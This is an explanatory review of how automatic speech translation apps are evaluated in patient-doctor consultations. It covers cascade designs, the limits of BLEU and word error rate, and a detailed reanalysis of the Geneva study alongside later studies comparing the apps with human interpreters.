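# Evaluating automatic speech translation in patient-doctor consultations: patient satisfaction, clinician judgement and the conditions for safe use

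## Speech translation apps, medical interpreters and what an evaluation can measure

A speech translation app recognises what someone says in one language, translates it into another and speaks the translation aloud. Google Translate and Microsoft Translator do this on a phone, and clinicians already use such apps informally when they and a patient share no language. Hospitals have also begun to try them officially. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* that an Australian hospital network was testing a real-time system in 10 languages. Of the network's patients, 45% speak a language other than English at home.

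Whether an app is good enough depends on what it would replace, and on what the evaluator decides to measure.

### The language barrier and the interpreter

About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", the usual definition of limited English proficiency. *A sequential, multiple assignment randomized trial*, a study of interpreter use in US clinics, lists problems that tend to accompany language barriers: poorer comprehension, longer hospital stays, less treatment for pain, more serious adverse events and higher mortality. Much of this is correlation, and people who speak little English often also differ from other patients in income and insurance. But in *Association of Language Barriers With Perioperative and Surgical Outcomes*, a systematic review, most studies found no link between limited English and readmission after surgery, and only one of five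 found more complications. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, cites a meta-analysis that comes closer to isolating the effect of language. Patients who shared no language with their clinicians had higher odds of returning to hospital, and access to verified interpreters narrowed the gap, though patients who get an interpreter may differ from those who do not.

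Recordings of single visits show how the harm can occur. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, another systematic review, summarises a 2003 study in which Flores and colleagues analysed 13 interpreted paediatric encounters with Spanish speakers. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies, and one mother was told to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, into both ears to treat an ear infection. Of all the errors, 63% had a potential clinical consequence. Errors by untrained interpreters were more likely to be serious than errors by hospital interpreters, but the hospital interpreters made some too, which matters when a study treats the professional as the gold standard.

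A professional interpreter is trained to interpret everything both sides say, without additions or omissions, and works in the room, by telephone or by video. This takes vocabulary that a relative may not have. An interpreter can also stop the conversation to ask what a vague phrase meant, or to point out that the patient seems to have answered a different question. *Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine* notes that the presence of relatives may also keep patients from speaking openly.

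Clinicians nevertheless often work without professional interpreters. *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication* (Hudelson and Chappuis, 2024) lists cost, availability and scheduling among the reasons. *Barriers to and solutions for addressing insufficient professional interpreter use* reports that, among surveyed doctors who faced language barriers, 58.7% blamed cumbersome organisation, 53.7% blamed a lack of funding and 44% did not know how to arrange an interpreter.

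Cost alone does not explain why doctors underuse interpreters. British Columbia has paid for interpreters for family doctors since 2017, yet the doctors use them in fewer than 10% of appropriate cases, according to *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada*. In Nordic children's cancer care, 81% of respondents to *Interpreter use in Nordic paediatric oncology care* had never met a financial obstacle to using an interpreter, but 65% sometimes or often lacked the time in acute situations.

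The value of a translation app depends partly on what clinicians use when they don't use a professional interpreter. Half of the Australian general practitioners in *Response to language barriers with patients from refugee background in general practice* reported falling back on bilingual staff, online translation apps or patients' friends and family. A trial that compares an app with a professional interpreter can show whether the app could replace the interpreter, but not whether it is better than a patient's relative when no interpreter is available.

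### One sentence through the app

Suppose a doctor has prescribed a blood thinner and tells a Spanish-speaking patient, "You can't take ibuprofen with these tablets," because the combination can cause bleeding. The classic app translates the warning in three stages.

Speech recognition turns the doctor's speech into written English. "Can't" and "can" sound similar in quick speech, so suppose the output is "You can take ibuprofen with these tablets" when the doctor said "can't". The translation stage receives only this text and correctly translates the wrong sentence as "Puede tomar ibuprofeno con estas pastillas". Speech synthesis then reads the Spanish aloud in a clear voice. The patient is now told they can do what the doctor forbade. Neither of them has reason to suspect an error, because the Spanish is grammatical and plausible, and the doctor cannot understand it. The doctor's best chance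 of catching the error was to read the English text on the screen.

Engineers call this design a cascade. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) points out that its translation stage cannot correct errors in the transcript. Even a small error can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) give the example of "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding".

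The transcript also omits prosody, which is the intonation, stress and rhythm of speech. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) lists this loss among the drawbacks of a cascade. A question marked only by tone can become a statement, as happened with "You don't have hypertension?" in the Geneva consultations that Hudelson and Chappuis studied.

Large language models have changed this design in two ways. In some systems, the model takes over the translation stage within the same chain. In others, which researchers call speech LLMs, the language model processes the recording directly. Some speech LLMs still produce a transcript first but keep access to the audio while translating, so in principle they could recover the lost "can't", though it is less clear how much this helps in practice. Papi and colleagues compared 6 speech LLMs with 16 other systems and found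 cascades the most reliable overall, though the best recent speech LLMs matched or beat them in various settings. They tested only models below 32 billion parameters, which excludes the largest commercial ones. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) found that commercial systems performed best on speech with hesitations and restarts, and that cascades performed best among the open-source systems.

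A pleasant voice is a poor guide to translation quality. Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, tested 1,248 combinations of system and language. The best and worst designs differed by more than 30% in how natural they sounded and how well they preserved the speaker's voice, but by only a few points in translation quality.

Other systems translate while the speaker is still talking. This saves time, but the software has to produce a translation before it has the whole sentence. In German the negation often comes late. "Ich nehme die Blutdrucktabletten seit März nicht mehr" means that the speaker stopped taking her blood pressure tablets in March, but up to the word "März" it reads as though she has been taking them since then. The system must wait, guess or correct a translation it has already spoken. Such a system may still be a cascade.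 *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) cites two cascades among that year's entries to a simultaneous translation competition.

### Five things to measure

Two careful studies of the same app can reach opposite conclusions because they measured different things. An evaluation could use at least five measures, and the ibuprofen sentence scores very differently on them.

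The cheapest to compute is the match with a reference translation, one that a competent person has written in advance. BLEU, the best-known score of this kind, counts how many of the output's words and runs of consecutive words also occur in the reference, and deducts something if the output is too short. Let the reference be "No puede tomar ibuprofeno con estas pastillas" (seven words). The app's dangerous version has six words, and every run in it occurs in the reference. Using runs of up to three words, and ignoring capital letters, the score is

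$$e^{1-7/6}\cdot(1\cdot 1\cdot 1)^{1/3}\approx 0.85$$

where the first factor is the penalty for shortness and the bracket holds the shares of matching one-, two- and three-word runs. Now take "Con estas pastillas no tome ibuprofeno" ("With these tablets, don't take ibuprofen"), which is correct and safe. It also has six words, but fewer of its runs match:

$$e^{1-7/6}\cdot\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/3}\approx 0.37$$

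So the version that could cause a bleed scores more than twice as high as the one that would prevent it. BLEU works better over long texts than single sentences, so this example is a little unfair to it, and the field has largely moved to trained neural scores that depend less on exact wording. IWSLT's *Offline ST track*, part of the main annual competition in speech translation, ranks entries by one of these scores, COMET, which is still based on similarity to a reference translation, and adds human evaluation of each team's best entry.

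An evaluator can instead count clinically significant errors, those that could change diagnosis, treatment, the patient's understanding or safety. Here the ibuprofen sentence fails outright. Finding such errors takes people with clinical knowledge, and automatic scores are a weak substitute, at least at the recognition stage, where Ellis and colleagues tested them. The standard score there is word error rate,

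$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

with $S$ words substituted, $D$ deleted and $I$ inserted, out of $N$ words spoken. Writing "can" for "can't" gives 1/7, or 14%. So does writing "tablet" for "tablets". The researchers had two clinicians judge 298 patient utterances containing transcription errors: would the error have changed their understanding of the patient's condition? Scores based on overlapping words, BLEU among them, separated harmless errors from serious ones worst. Scores based on meaning did better, but none was reliable. The clinicians themselves agreed on only 79% of the utterances, mostly because they drew the line between no impact and minimal impact in different places. All the speech was English, so the study covers recognition and leaves translation out.

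An average score can also hide a serious error, since an app might translate 99 instructions perfectly and reverse the hundredth. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes that certain failures, such as a missed warning sign after an operation, should block deployment however good the average is. Hussein acknowledges that nobody has yet tested this framework in practice, but it takes account of the harm a single wrong instruction can do.

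Asking patients whether they understood the doctor can miss translation errors. If the app mistranslates an instruction into clear Spanish, the patient will say yes because she understood the Spanish. Asking her to repeat the instruction in her own words would expose the error, provided the listener knows what the doctor meant without relying on the same app.

Satisfaction is an even less reliable guide to accuracy. A doctor and patient could both be delighted with a consultation in which something important was mistranslated. A slow and awkward exchange can also annoy everyone even though it gets everything across. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people stop using tools they dislike and a patient who feels uncomfortable may say less.

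Last, an evaluator can ask whether the consultation achieved its purpose, which here was to keep the patient from taking ibuprofen. The result can differ from satisfaction. In Geneva, clinicians reported reaching their goals in 82.7% of consultations and being satisfied with the communication in 53.8%. Whether the purpose was achieved is probably the most important measure, but evaluators usually assess it by asking the clinician afterwards. The doctor who said "can't" would tick "goal achieved", unaware of the error. Asking clinicians therefore won't reveal silent errors, which is a good reason to follow Briva-Iglesias in asking for evidence of what patients correctly did next.

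### Downie and Moorkens on automatic scores

Few evaluations include follow-up, because automatic scores are quicker and cheaper. In *What do the metrics mean?*, Downie and Moorkens (2026) argue that these scores are inadequate for the purposes people now use them for, whether the interpreter is a human or a machine.

Downie and Moorkens start from the original purpose of the scores, which was to give developers of text translation a fast way to tell whether a change had improved their system. They argue that every later version, however sophisticated, keeps the same unstated definition of quality, that output is good if it reflects enough features of the source. They call this backwards-looking. The scores don't account for who is speaking, to whom or for what purpose.

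They add that research on human interpreting has found that quality varies with those things. At one philosophy conference, everyone the researcher Ebru Diriker asked put fidelity to the speaker's meaning first, but no two agreed on what that was. In another study, users described the interpreter as a neutral conduit when answering general questions, but when asked about their own event, they wanted the interpreter to explain cultural terms and clear up misunderstandings. Observers also differ on what counts as an error. One study of church interpreting treated added linking words as a help to listeners, while another marked similar additions as mistakes. Downie and Moorkens conclude that evaluators should first ask how far the interpreting achieved its purpose in the situation where people used it.

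Automatic scores often agree with human raters, which is an obvious objection. They respond that agreement rises when raters use highly structured forms, because the forms lead raters to judge quality more narrowly, closer to what the automatic scores measure. That may be right, but agreement could also rise because structured forms make human ratings less noisy.

Newer experiments support the sceptics on prosody. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested scores on 15,972 pairs of translations in which only the speaker's stress, intonation, pauses, emotion or politeness showed which was correct. Scores computed from text alone necessarily performed at chance. Two existing scores that use the recording did no better: one picked the right translation about 51% of the time, the other between 20% and 38%, depending on the language. The benchmark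 by Koudounas and colleagues gives the sceptics less support. In their listening tests, which included medical speech, the best scores for each field tracked human judgement closely (a rank correlation of 0.90 or more). But listeners judging a clip assess only the output, so their judgements don't show what a patient would do with the instruction.

Downie and Moorkens do think the scores can be used to set a first baseline, compare automated systems, and test general claims about interpreting on large collections of data, but only alongside other methods.

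Downie and Moorkens go too far, though, when they say that the search for a repeatable automatic method fails because interpreted situations are not repeatable. Medicine learns from averaging over consultations even though no two are alike. If nothing carried over from one situation to another, the field studies they prefer would not help other hospitals either. Their argument needs only the weaker claim that a high score is poor evidence that this patient will not take the ibuprofen. That claim still leaves room for a modest routine use of automatic testing. When a supplier replaces the model behind an app, a hospital can run the same few hundred sentences through the old and new versions and have a clinician and a translator read the translations that changed.

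## The Geneva study: how patients and clinicians judged the app

Downie and Moorkens cite the Geneva study by Hudelson and Chappuis as an example of the purpose-based evaluation they recommend. Doctors, nurses and other staff used a speech translation app with their own patients in routine appointments, then both staff and patients answered questions about how it had gone. Hudelson and Chappuis knew of only two earlier studies of such apps in natural settings. Both covered only Spanish, in places with little or no access to interpreters, where people may welcome almost any help. The Geneva participants spoke many languages and were used to working with interpreters, so they had something better to compare the app with.

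### Who took part, and in which consultations

The study took place in the Primary Care Division of Geneva University Hospitals, which sees outpatients. About 12% of the hospitals' patients speak no French. Staff have had access to in-person and telephone interpreters since 1999. Hudelson and Chappuis chose this division because it uses interpreters more than any other.

The fourteen volunteers were five doctors, six nurses and three allied health professionals (a group that includes dieticians). They could use Microsoft Translator, a free app, on an Android phone, or the Pocketalk W, a handheld translation device meant for those who could not or would not use their phones. Hudelson and Chappuis asked each volunteer to use the tool in at least five consultations, to get used to it. The total was 60 consultations rather than the expected minimum of 70, so some volunteers held fewer than five.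 Most had used Google Translate before, but none knew Microsoft Translator, so the ratings come mostly from beginners.

In brief instructions, volunteers learned how to choose the languages and when to tap the microphone, and Hudelson and Chappuis advised them to use plain language and complete sentences. The volunteers chose the consultations themselves, but the app had to be able to both recognise and speak the patient's language. They were also told to avoid appointments in which they expected an emotionally charged discussion or needed informed consent, meaning the patient's agreement to a treatment after hearing about its risks.

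If the clinic had already booked an interpreter, the interpreter waited outside the room in case the app failed. In unplanned consultations, the clinician could phone an interpreter if needed.

These precautions protected the patients but also limit how widely the results apply. The ratings come from consultations that a willing clinician thought suitable for an app. Clinicians may be most tempted to use an app in quite different situations, for example when a frightened patient arrives without an appointment and nobody can find an interpreter.

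Volunteers tried the Pocketalk in four consultations, in Albanian, Tamil, Italian and English, and all four were unsatisfactory. The device recognised speech so poorly that the translations made no sense, and the spoken output came late or not at all, probably because of unstable networks. Hudelson and Chappuis abandoned the device and also set aside four consultations in which Microsoft Translator could offer only written translation for the patient's language. That left 52 consultations in 13 languages.

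Leaving out the Pocketalk is reasonable if the aim is to learn how people experience an app that works, but a hospital about to buy translation devices might prefer to count the failures. Counting those four consultations as having missed their goals and left the clinician dissatisfied lowers the share that achieved their goals from 82.7% to 76.8% (43 of 56), and the share with a satisfied clinician from 53.8% to 50%.

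### Goals achieved, clinicians dissatisfied

After each consultation, the clinician filled in a short form. Most questions were yes-or-no, but the one on satisfaction had four options, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". Patients answered fewer questions, and often none.

| | All languages | European languages | Non-European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician achieved the goals | 43/52 (82.7%) | 32/34 (94.1%) | 11/18 (61.1%) |
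| Clinician understood the patient | 37/52 (71.2%) | 30/34 (88.2%) | 7/18 (38.9%) |
| Clinician thought the patient understood | 40/52 (76.9%) | 30/34 (88.2%) | 10/18 (55.6%) |
| Both of these (two-way understanding) | 34/52 (65.4%) | 28/34 (82.4%) | 6/18 (33.3%) |
| Clinician thought the next steps were clear to the patient | 44/52 (84.6%) | 32/34 (94.1%) | 13/18 (72.2%) |
| Clinician satisfied | 28/52 (53.8%) | 24/34 (70.6%) | 4/18 (22.2%) |
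| Clinician willing to use the app again | 37/52 (71.2%) | 29/34 (85.3%) | 8/18 (44.4%) |
| Patient found communication easy | 36/41 (87.8%) | 27/27 (100%) | 9/14 (64.3%) |
| Patient satisfied | 10/11 (90.9%) | 9/9 (100%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| Patient willing to use the app again | 37/42 (88.1%) | 28/28 (100%) | 9/14 (64.3%) |

One cell here differs from the published table, which gives 9/18 for satisfied patients who spoke non-European languages. That figure cannot be right, because only 11 patients answered the question and nine of them spoke European languages. The cell here gives 1/2, calculated from the totals. The row on next steps also contains an error, since 32 and 13 add up to 45, not 44. The abstract gives slightly different percentages for some answers, such as 86% of patients finding communication easy. These discrepancies do not change the overall findings.

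In at least 15 consultations, the clinician achieved the goals but was not satisfied (43 minus 28). The goal of a follow-up visit may be modest, such as checking that a patient is taking a medicine correctly, and a clinician can achieve it by repeating, rephrasing and writing down the name of the medicine. Hudelson and Chappuis saw people do all three. A clinician who has worked that hard for a simple answer can tick "yes" for the goal and still be "somewhat dissatisfied" with the consultation.

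The counts also suggest what clinicians meant by achieving their goals. Clinicians understood the patient in 37 consultations, thought the patient understood them in 40, and reported both in 34. So the number in which at least one side understood the other is

$$37+40-34=43,$$

which is exactly the number in which clinicians achieved their goals. The same match appears within each language group: 30 + 30 − 28 = 32 for European languages, and 7 + 10 − 6 = 11 for the others. Hudelson and Chappuis published totals rather than individual forms, so these may not be the same consultations. But the totals are what one would expect if clinicians ticked "goals achieved" whenever information had got through in at least one direction.

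Even if the match is a coincidence, clinicians reported achieving their goals in at least nine consultations without two-way understanding. In at least six, they had not sufficiently understood the patient. This is a weakness of goal achievement as a measure, because a doctor who has not understood the patient cannot know whether the patient raised a problem that should have become a goal.

But poor understanding does not explain all of the dissatisfaction. Clinicians reported two-way understanding in 34 consultations and satisfaction in 28, so in at least six they were dissatisfied even though they thought both sides had understood. Their comments suggest that the effort of using the app contributed. Without being prompted, they cited their own and their patients' lack of practice, which slowed the conversation and could lead to poor translations. Some found it tedious at first to speak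 carefully, because an interpreter can usually make sense of a half-finished sentence. A few thought a consultation could take even longer than with an interpreter if they had to explain the app first.

Several nurses, however, preferred the app to telephone interpreters, who were not always available quickly and often worked in noisy places. Clinicians' opinions of the app seem to have depended partly on which kind of interpreter they compared it with.

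If lack of practice was the main problem, satisfaction should rise as clinicians gain experience, and some did write that the app got easier to use. Hudelson and Chappuis do not report whether a volunteer's fifth consultation went better than the first, which would have tested this directly. In many cases practice would also help only the clinician, because a clinic will keep seeing patients who have never used the app.

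The 53.8% satisfaction figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the form asked how satisfied the clinician was with "today's consultation", but Hudelson and Chappuis report the answers as satisfaction with communication. Clinicians can be dissatisfied with a consultation for other reasons, although the comments suggest that most had the app in mind. Second, the study had no comparison group. If the same clinicians were satisfied with 95% of their interpreted consultations, the app would look much worse than if they were satisfied with 60%.

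In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) read the gap between goals and satisfaction as a sign that clinicians may overestimate how well communication went, and that translation failures are hard to detect as they happen. Such failures probably are hard to detect, but the gap is poor evidence for this. Both figures come from the same clinicians, and a dissatisfied clinician has noticed that something is wrong. An unnoticed error would leave both ratings high. Feinberg and colleagues make a stronger point when they object that studies of live consultations have relied on satisfaction and goals without checking the translations. Hudelson and Chappuis did not systematically check them either, and acknowledge that important misunderstandings may have gone undetected.

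### European and non-European languages

Clinicians were satisfied with 24 of 34 consultations in European languages and 4 of 18 in other languages, a difference of 48 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval, which treats the 52 consultations as independent, runs from 24 to 73 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger because 14 clinicians held all the consultations, so one impatient clinician could have given several poor ratings. Even so, the difference is too big to dismiss as chance.

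The gap between European languages and the others also appears in every row of the table. Among the clinicians' answers, it is widest for whether the clinician understood the patient, at 88.2% for European languages and 38.9% for the others. It is narrower for whether the patient understood the clinician, at 88.2% and 55.6%.

One explanation is that patients' speech is harder for the app to recognise. A patient may speak a regional form of Arabic and have just seen the app for the first time, while the clinician speaks French and has had advice on how to speak to it. Hudelson and Chappuis attribute the worse results mainly to failures to recognise and translate patients' speech, and 16 of the 36 clinicians' comments were about this problem.

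Another, less reassuring explanation is that clinicians could see when the French output was nonsense, but most could not judge the Arabic or Tamil that the app spoke to the patient. They had to infer from the patient's reaction whether the app had conveyed their message. The 55.6% therefore rests on guesses that most of them could not check, and it may well be too high.

Feinberg and colleagues tested this direction, from doctor to patient, with a newer app. They took 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded outpatient visits. In early 2026 an investigator read them aloud to Google Translate, which translated them into six languages. Interpreters who had completed a recognised training course translated the same passages. Other translators then translated both versions back into English, and a clinician judged whether the errors mattered medically, without knowing which version was which.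 The app made errors that mattered medically in 28 of 84 translations, compared with 4 of 84 for the interpreters. In Arabic, one of the Geneva languages, the app made such errors in 5 of 14.

These rates probably overstate the risk in a consultation like those in Geneva. The passages averaged 78.5 words and kept the doctors' hesitations, whereas the Geneva volunteers were advised to speak plainly, and their exchanges went most smoothly when they spoke in short turns. But errors do occur in the direction that the clinician cannot check.

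In the same test, Google Translate's accuracy did not seem to depend on whether a language was European. It made clinically significant errors in 2 of 14 passages each for Spanish and Vietnamese, compared with 4 for Amharic, 5 for Arabic, 7 for Swahili and 8 for Burmese. Feinberg and colleagues suspect that the less common languages have too little training data, which would explain why Vietnamese did as well as Spanish.

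The Geneva comments also suggest that where a language comes from is a poor guide to how well the app will translate it. One of the patients whose speech it translated poorly was a non-native speaker of Russian, a European language. Clinicians noted that the app worked well with patients who spoke a standard form of their language. Hudelson and Chappuis therefore expect it to succeed with speakers of European languages and with speakers of other languages who can produce and understand a standard form.

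Other differences between the groups may have contributed. Someone who speaks Spanish or Portuguese can often guess at French, and clinicians thought the app suited patients with only a partial language barrier. Literacy and familiarity with smartphones may have differed too. The published figures do not separate the six non-European languages, so a hospital cannot tell from them whether the app did badly only in Arabic, for example, or in Chinese too. The hospital would need to test the app in each language and dialect its patients speak.

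### Were patients happier than clinicians?

In their summary of the Geneva results, Downie and Moorkens say that patients reported much higher satisfaction than professionals did. The percentages seem to support this, with 90.9% of patients and 53.8% of clinicians satisfied, but only 11 patients answered the satisfaction question.

The question appeared only on the form that Hudelson used after sitting in on a consultation, not on the list that clinicians put to their patients. Hudelson observed 13 consultations with Microsoft Translator. In two, the clinician had to call in the interpreter because the patient, who could not read, was reluctant to try the app and became visibly upset. It is unclear from the published results whether these were the two patients without a satisfaction rating. If they were, and both were dissatisfied, the share of satisfied patients would be 10 of 13, or 76.9%.

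Nine of the 11 also spoke European languages, for which clinicians were happier too. It is fairer to compare 9 of 9 patients with 24 of 34 clinicians. Nine out of nine is not decisive, because it would happen about one time in 20 even if the true rate were 72%, close to the clinicians' 70.6%.

Far more patients (41) rated how easy communication was, but clinicians had no matching question, and a patient can find a conversation easy without being satisfied with it. The best comparison is willingness to use the app again, because both groups answered nearly the same question. Of 42 patients, 37 (88.1%) said yes, as did clinicians after 37 of 52 consultations (71.2%). The gap between patients and clinicians on this question is 17 percentage points, rather than 37.

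The number who said yes is the same on both sides. The percentages differ only because ten patients have no recorded answer. If $m$ of those ten would have said yes, the patients' true rate is

$$\frac{37+m}{52}.$$

If all ten had said no, the rate would be 71.2%, the same as the clinicians'. If five had said yes, it would be 80.8%, and if all ten had, 90.4%. The missing answers could therefore account for the whole gap between patients and clinicians, but they could not reverse it.

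The ten would probably not all have refused, but the missing answers may well be worse than the recorded ones. Most clinicians said they had forgotten to ask or had no time, and Hudelson and Chappuis suspect that some may have avoided asking, consciously or not, when communication had been difficult. A real lack of time would also suggest worse answers, because a consultation in which the app keeps failing is likely to overrun.

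Of the 18 patients who spoke non-European languages, 14 (78%) answered the question about using the app again, compared with 28 of the 34 speakers of European languages (82%). The app did worse with non-European languages, so this gap should be much larger if clinicians had mainly skipped the difficult consultations. With so few patients this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the true figure lies somewhere between the extremes.

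The recorded answers have their own problem because, in most consultations, the clinician asked for them face to face. The question was whether the patient would be willing to communicate "with me" again using the app, so a patient who said no was turning down the doctor as well as the software. The clinician probably also asked it through the app, since the two had little or no language in common. If so, the question was hardest to put to the patients whom the app served worst.

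Patients hesitate to criticise doctors even when they share a language and answer on paper. In *Rating Communication in GP Consultations* (Burt, Abel and colleagues, 2016), four trained doctors rated the communication in 56 filmed consultations with English general practitioners. Of the 19 consultations the raters put in the bottom third, patients gave eight of them 75 or more out of 100. This alone does not show that the patients were being polite, because they may have valued something the raters did not score.

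A second study from the same project comes closer to showing it. In *Investigating the meaning of 'good' or 'very good' patient evaluations of care*, Burt, Newbould and colleagues (2017) showed 50 patients the film of their own consultation and asked about their ratings. No patient had ticked "poor" for anything. Where they had ticked "good", only 42% of their comments about that aspect of care were positive, and 19% were negative. One patient who had given a favourable rating said of the doctor, "She wasn't very caring and she wasn't concerned about it at all."

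Gratitude may push ratings up further. *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada* mentions studies in which patients were grateful to receive care whatever the type of interpreting. Such gratitude would raise scores for both apps and interpreters, which is another reason not to read 88% as a measure of the app's quality.

Both English studies conclude that patients' ratings are more useful for comparisons than as absolute scores. On that view, the most informative patient result from Geneva is the difference between language groups. All 28 speakers of European languages who answered were willing to use the app again, while five of the 14 speakers of other languages were not. Politeness probably affected both groups, so it does not easily explain the difference.

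Part of the gap between patients and clinicians may still be real. If the app handled the clinician's French better than the patient's language, patients received better translations than clinicians did. Some patients also benefited in ways that clinicians did not. A woman who was hard of hearing could read the translations, and said it was the first time she had understood everything without asking anyone to repeat themselves. Another patient thought the app could make her sister less dependent on a controlling husband who translated for her. Several patients asked for help installing the app on their own phones.

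Both willingness figures also carry a condition that is easy to lose in a summary. The question was whether the person would use the app again *if an interpreter was not available*. A yes means that the app is better than having no interpreter. It doesn't mean that the patient would choose the app over one. (Geneva patients did answer a direct comparison, but only for intimate matters.)

### Live consultations since Geneva

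Hudelson and Chappuis do not date their consultations, but they cite an April 2023 version of Microsoft Translator and published their paper in February 2024. They tested a classic cascade in a version that is old by late 2026, so the ratings are a poor guide to how well a current app recognises Arabic. The findings about people should last longer, because new patients will still need to learn when to speak and will probably still be polite to their doctors.

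Few researchers have repeated the exercise with newer systems. *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice*, a review from December 2025, found no evidence of AI applications that replicate an in-person interpreter. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, a review from October 2026, states that nobody has tested AI tools for real-time spoken interpretation. That may be true of emergency departments, but the Geneva study shows that it is not true of medicine as a whole.

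At least two small studies have followed. *Improving Communication in Neurology Through a Conversational AI Translation Assistant*, a 2026 conference abstract by Miri and Goldstein, describes four neurology visits in Spanish or Mandarin. In each visit, a video interpreter covered the initial history and the examination, and the AI system then took over for clarification, longer discussion and advice. At the end, the patients could return to the interpreter, but all four preferred to stay with the AI. They and the physician described the conversation as clearer and more natural.

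This preference is encouraging evidence about patients' comfort, since they had used both an interpreter and the AI within about an hour. But there were only four patients, and they stated their preference after the interpreter had already interpreted the opening history, where a misunderstood symptom could have misdirected the whole visit. Miri and Goldstein also don't report checking the translations.

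Chow, Maurya and colleagues, in *The feasibility of using artificial intelligence-powered translation software* (2026), did include such a check. Ten Arabic-speaking women with low-risk pregnancies attended two appointments at a hospital in Sydney in mid-2025. They spoke through an interpreter at the first appointment and used an app at the second. The researchers had designed the app with midwives, pregnant women and language staff. An interpreter listened to the second appointment and later reviewed the transcript.

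The women were less enthusiastic than the Geneva patients. Five of the ten were satisfied, and seven said the app needed improvement. When asked which they would prefer in future, with no condition about availability, seven chose a human interpreter. They had recently had an interpreted appointment to compare with, which may explain some of the difference. The language may explain the rest, since Geneva clinicians had also complained about Arabic, among other languages. The causes of trouble were also familiar: dialect, soft voices, mixing two languages in one sentence, and uncertainty about when to speak. The hospital's guest Wi-Fi caused delays until the team switched to a mobile connection.

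The interpreters judged the translations much more harshly than the women did. They concluded that nine of the ten failed to convey the same meaning as the English. They found factual errors in six and considered four misleading enough that they might cause harm. Since only one translation conveyed the right meaning, at least four of the five satisfied women had a consultation that was mistranslated. This is direct evidence for a concern about the Geneva ratings, that patients can be satisfied with a conversation the app has translated badly. It does not show that any satisfied patient received dangerous information, because the four potentially harmful translations could all have come from the consultations of women who were not satisfied.

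The interpreters' scores may deserve less weight because the interpreters knew they were judging a machine, and one that might compete for their work. A single interpreter also carried out nine of the ten assessments, so one strict marker could have produced most of the result. Chow and colleagues raise these objections themselves. They collected no ratings from the midwives, so nobody can use their data to retest the gap between patients and clinicians. Nobody scored the interpreted appointments in the same way, so the study cannot show how many errors the interpreters would have made. A fairer test would have assessors judge translations by the app and by an interpreter without knowing which was which.

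## How people have to speak: hesitation, plain language and full sentences

Hudelson sat in on 15 of the Geneva consultations and noted what went wrong. Much of the trouble came from ordinary habits of speech, such as hesitating, leaving sentences unfinished and asking questions by tone of voice alone. An interpreter can usually cope with these habits, but an app may not, so the usual advice is to speak to it in plain language and full sentences. This advice is probably good and takes little effort to follow, but most direct tests of it have used written text, and it is unclear how much it helps in a consultation.

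### What confused the app in Geneva

Hudelson and Chappuis report that fillers, stutters and pauses led to recognition and translation errors. They give no counts, so the study can't show whether hesitation caused more errors than dialect, for example.

The app also turned questions marked only by tone, such as "You don't have hypertension?", into statements. Speakers can avoid this by using words that mark the sentence as a question. French speakers often ask by tone alone, but "Est-ce que vous avez de l'hypertension ?" still reads as a question without its question mark. This wording also avoids the negative, which is useful because in some languages answering "yes" to a negative question means "yes, you're right, I don't".

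The app also ran separate numbers together, rendering "one, two, three" as 123. A patient who takes one tablet at breakfast and two at dinner might answer "one, two" when the doctor asks how many. If the app joined the numbers, the doctor could hear "twelve", a believable daily total for someone with several illnesses. Geneva clinicians sometimes wrote numbers down, which avoids the problem. Naming the thing counted each time ("one tablet at breakfast") should also help.

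Dialect is harder to work around. The app had trouble with Maghrebi Arabic, the group of dialects spoken from Morocco to Libya, and newer recognition software still does. In *Almieyar* (2026), a test of speech recognition across Arabic dialects, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe had a word error rate of 34.9% on Maghrebi speech and 49.7% on Egyptian. *Arab Voices* (2026) compares 14 models on other recordings, and the lowest word error rates were 74% for Tunisian, 78% for Algerian and 80% for Moroccan. These rates overstate the recognition errors, because Arabic dialects have no fixed spelling and a variant spelling counts as a wrong word. GPT-4o-transcribe got only 15.7% of the characters wrong in Maghrebi. Still, plain language won't help a patient whose words the software cannot recognise. Switching to standard Arabic would help, but it is the language of schools and news broadcasts, and patients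 with little schooling may not speak it.

Some people mixed languages. One Spanish speaker used the French word "rendez-vous" for an appointment instead of "cita". Migrants often pick up such words in the offices and clinics where they need them, and may not notice that they have switched. The French-speaking clinician could probably understand the word without the app. A French term from the clinician in an otherwise translated sentence would be riskier, since the patient may not know it.

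Finally, speakers sometimes forgot to tap the microphone or started talking before it was active, so the app missed part of what they said, which matters most when the missing word is "no" or "don't".

### How people noticed and repaired errors

Speakers tended to look at the listener, tap the microphone and then look at the phone to see whether the app had recognised their words. While the translation played, they often watched the listener's face. If the listener frowned or laughed, they realised that something had gone wrong and rephrased, or the listener asked what they meant. Occasionally listeners let a poor translation pass because they had understood the rest.

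Checking the transcript works only if the speaker can read, which is one reason clinicians thought the app suited literate patients. Watching the listener's face can reveal a nonsensical translation, but neither check catches a plausible mistranslation of a correct transcript. Hudelson and Chappuis say people noticed errors quickly, but Hudelson's checklist covered obvious errors, so this may be true only of the errors somebody noticed.

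In the smoothest exchanges, the clinician explained and demonstrated the app, did not rush, spoke in short turns, used simple language, and wrote down things like the names of medicines. When people were short of time or new to the app, they hesitated more, which could lead to more errors. Errors could also cause hesitation, since an app that keeps failing will fluster the person using it. A complicated medical problem could cause both.

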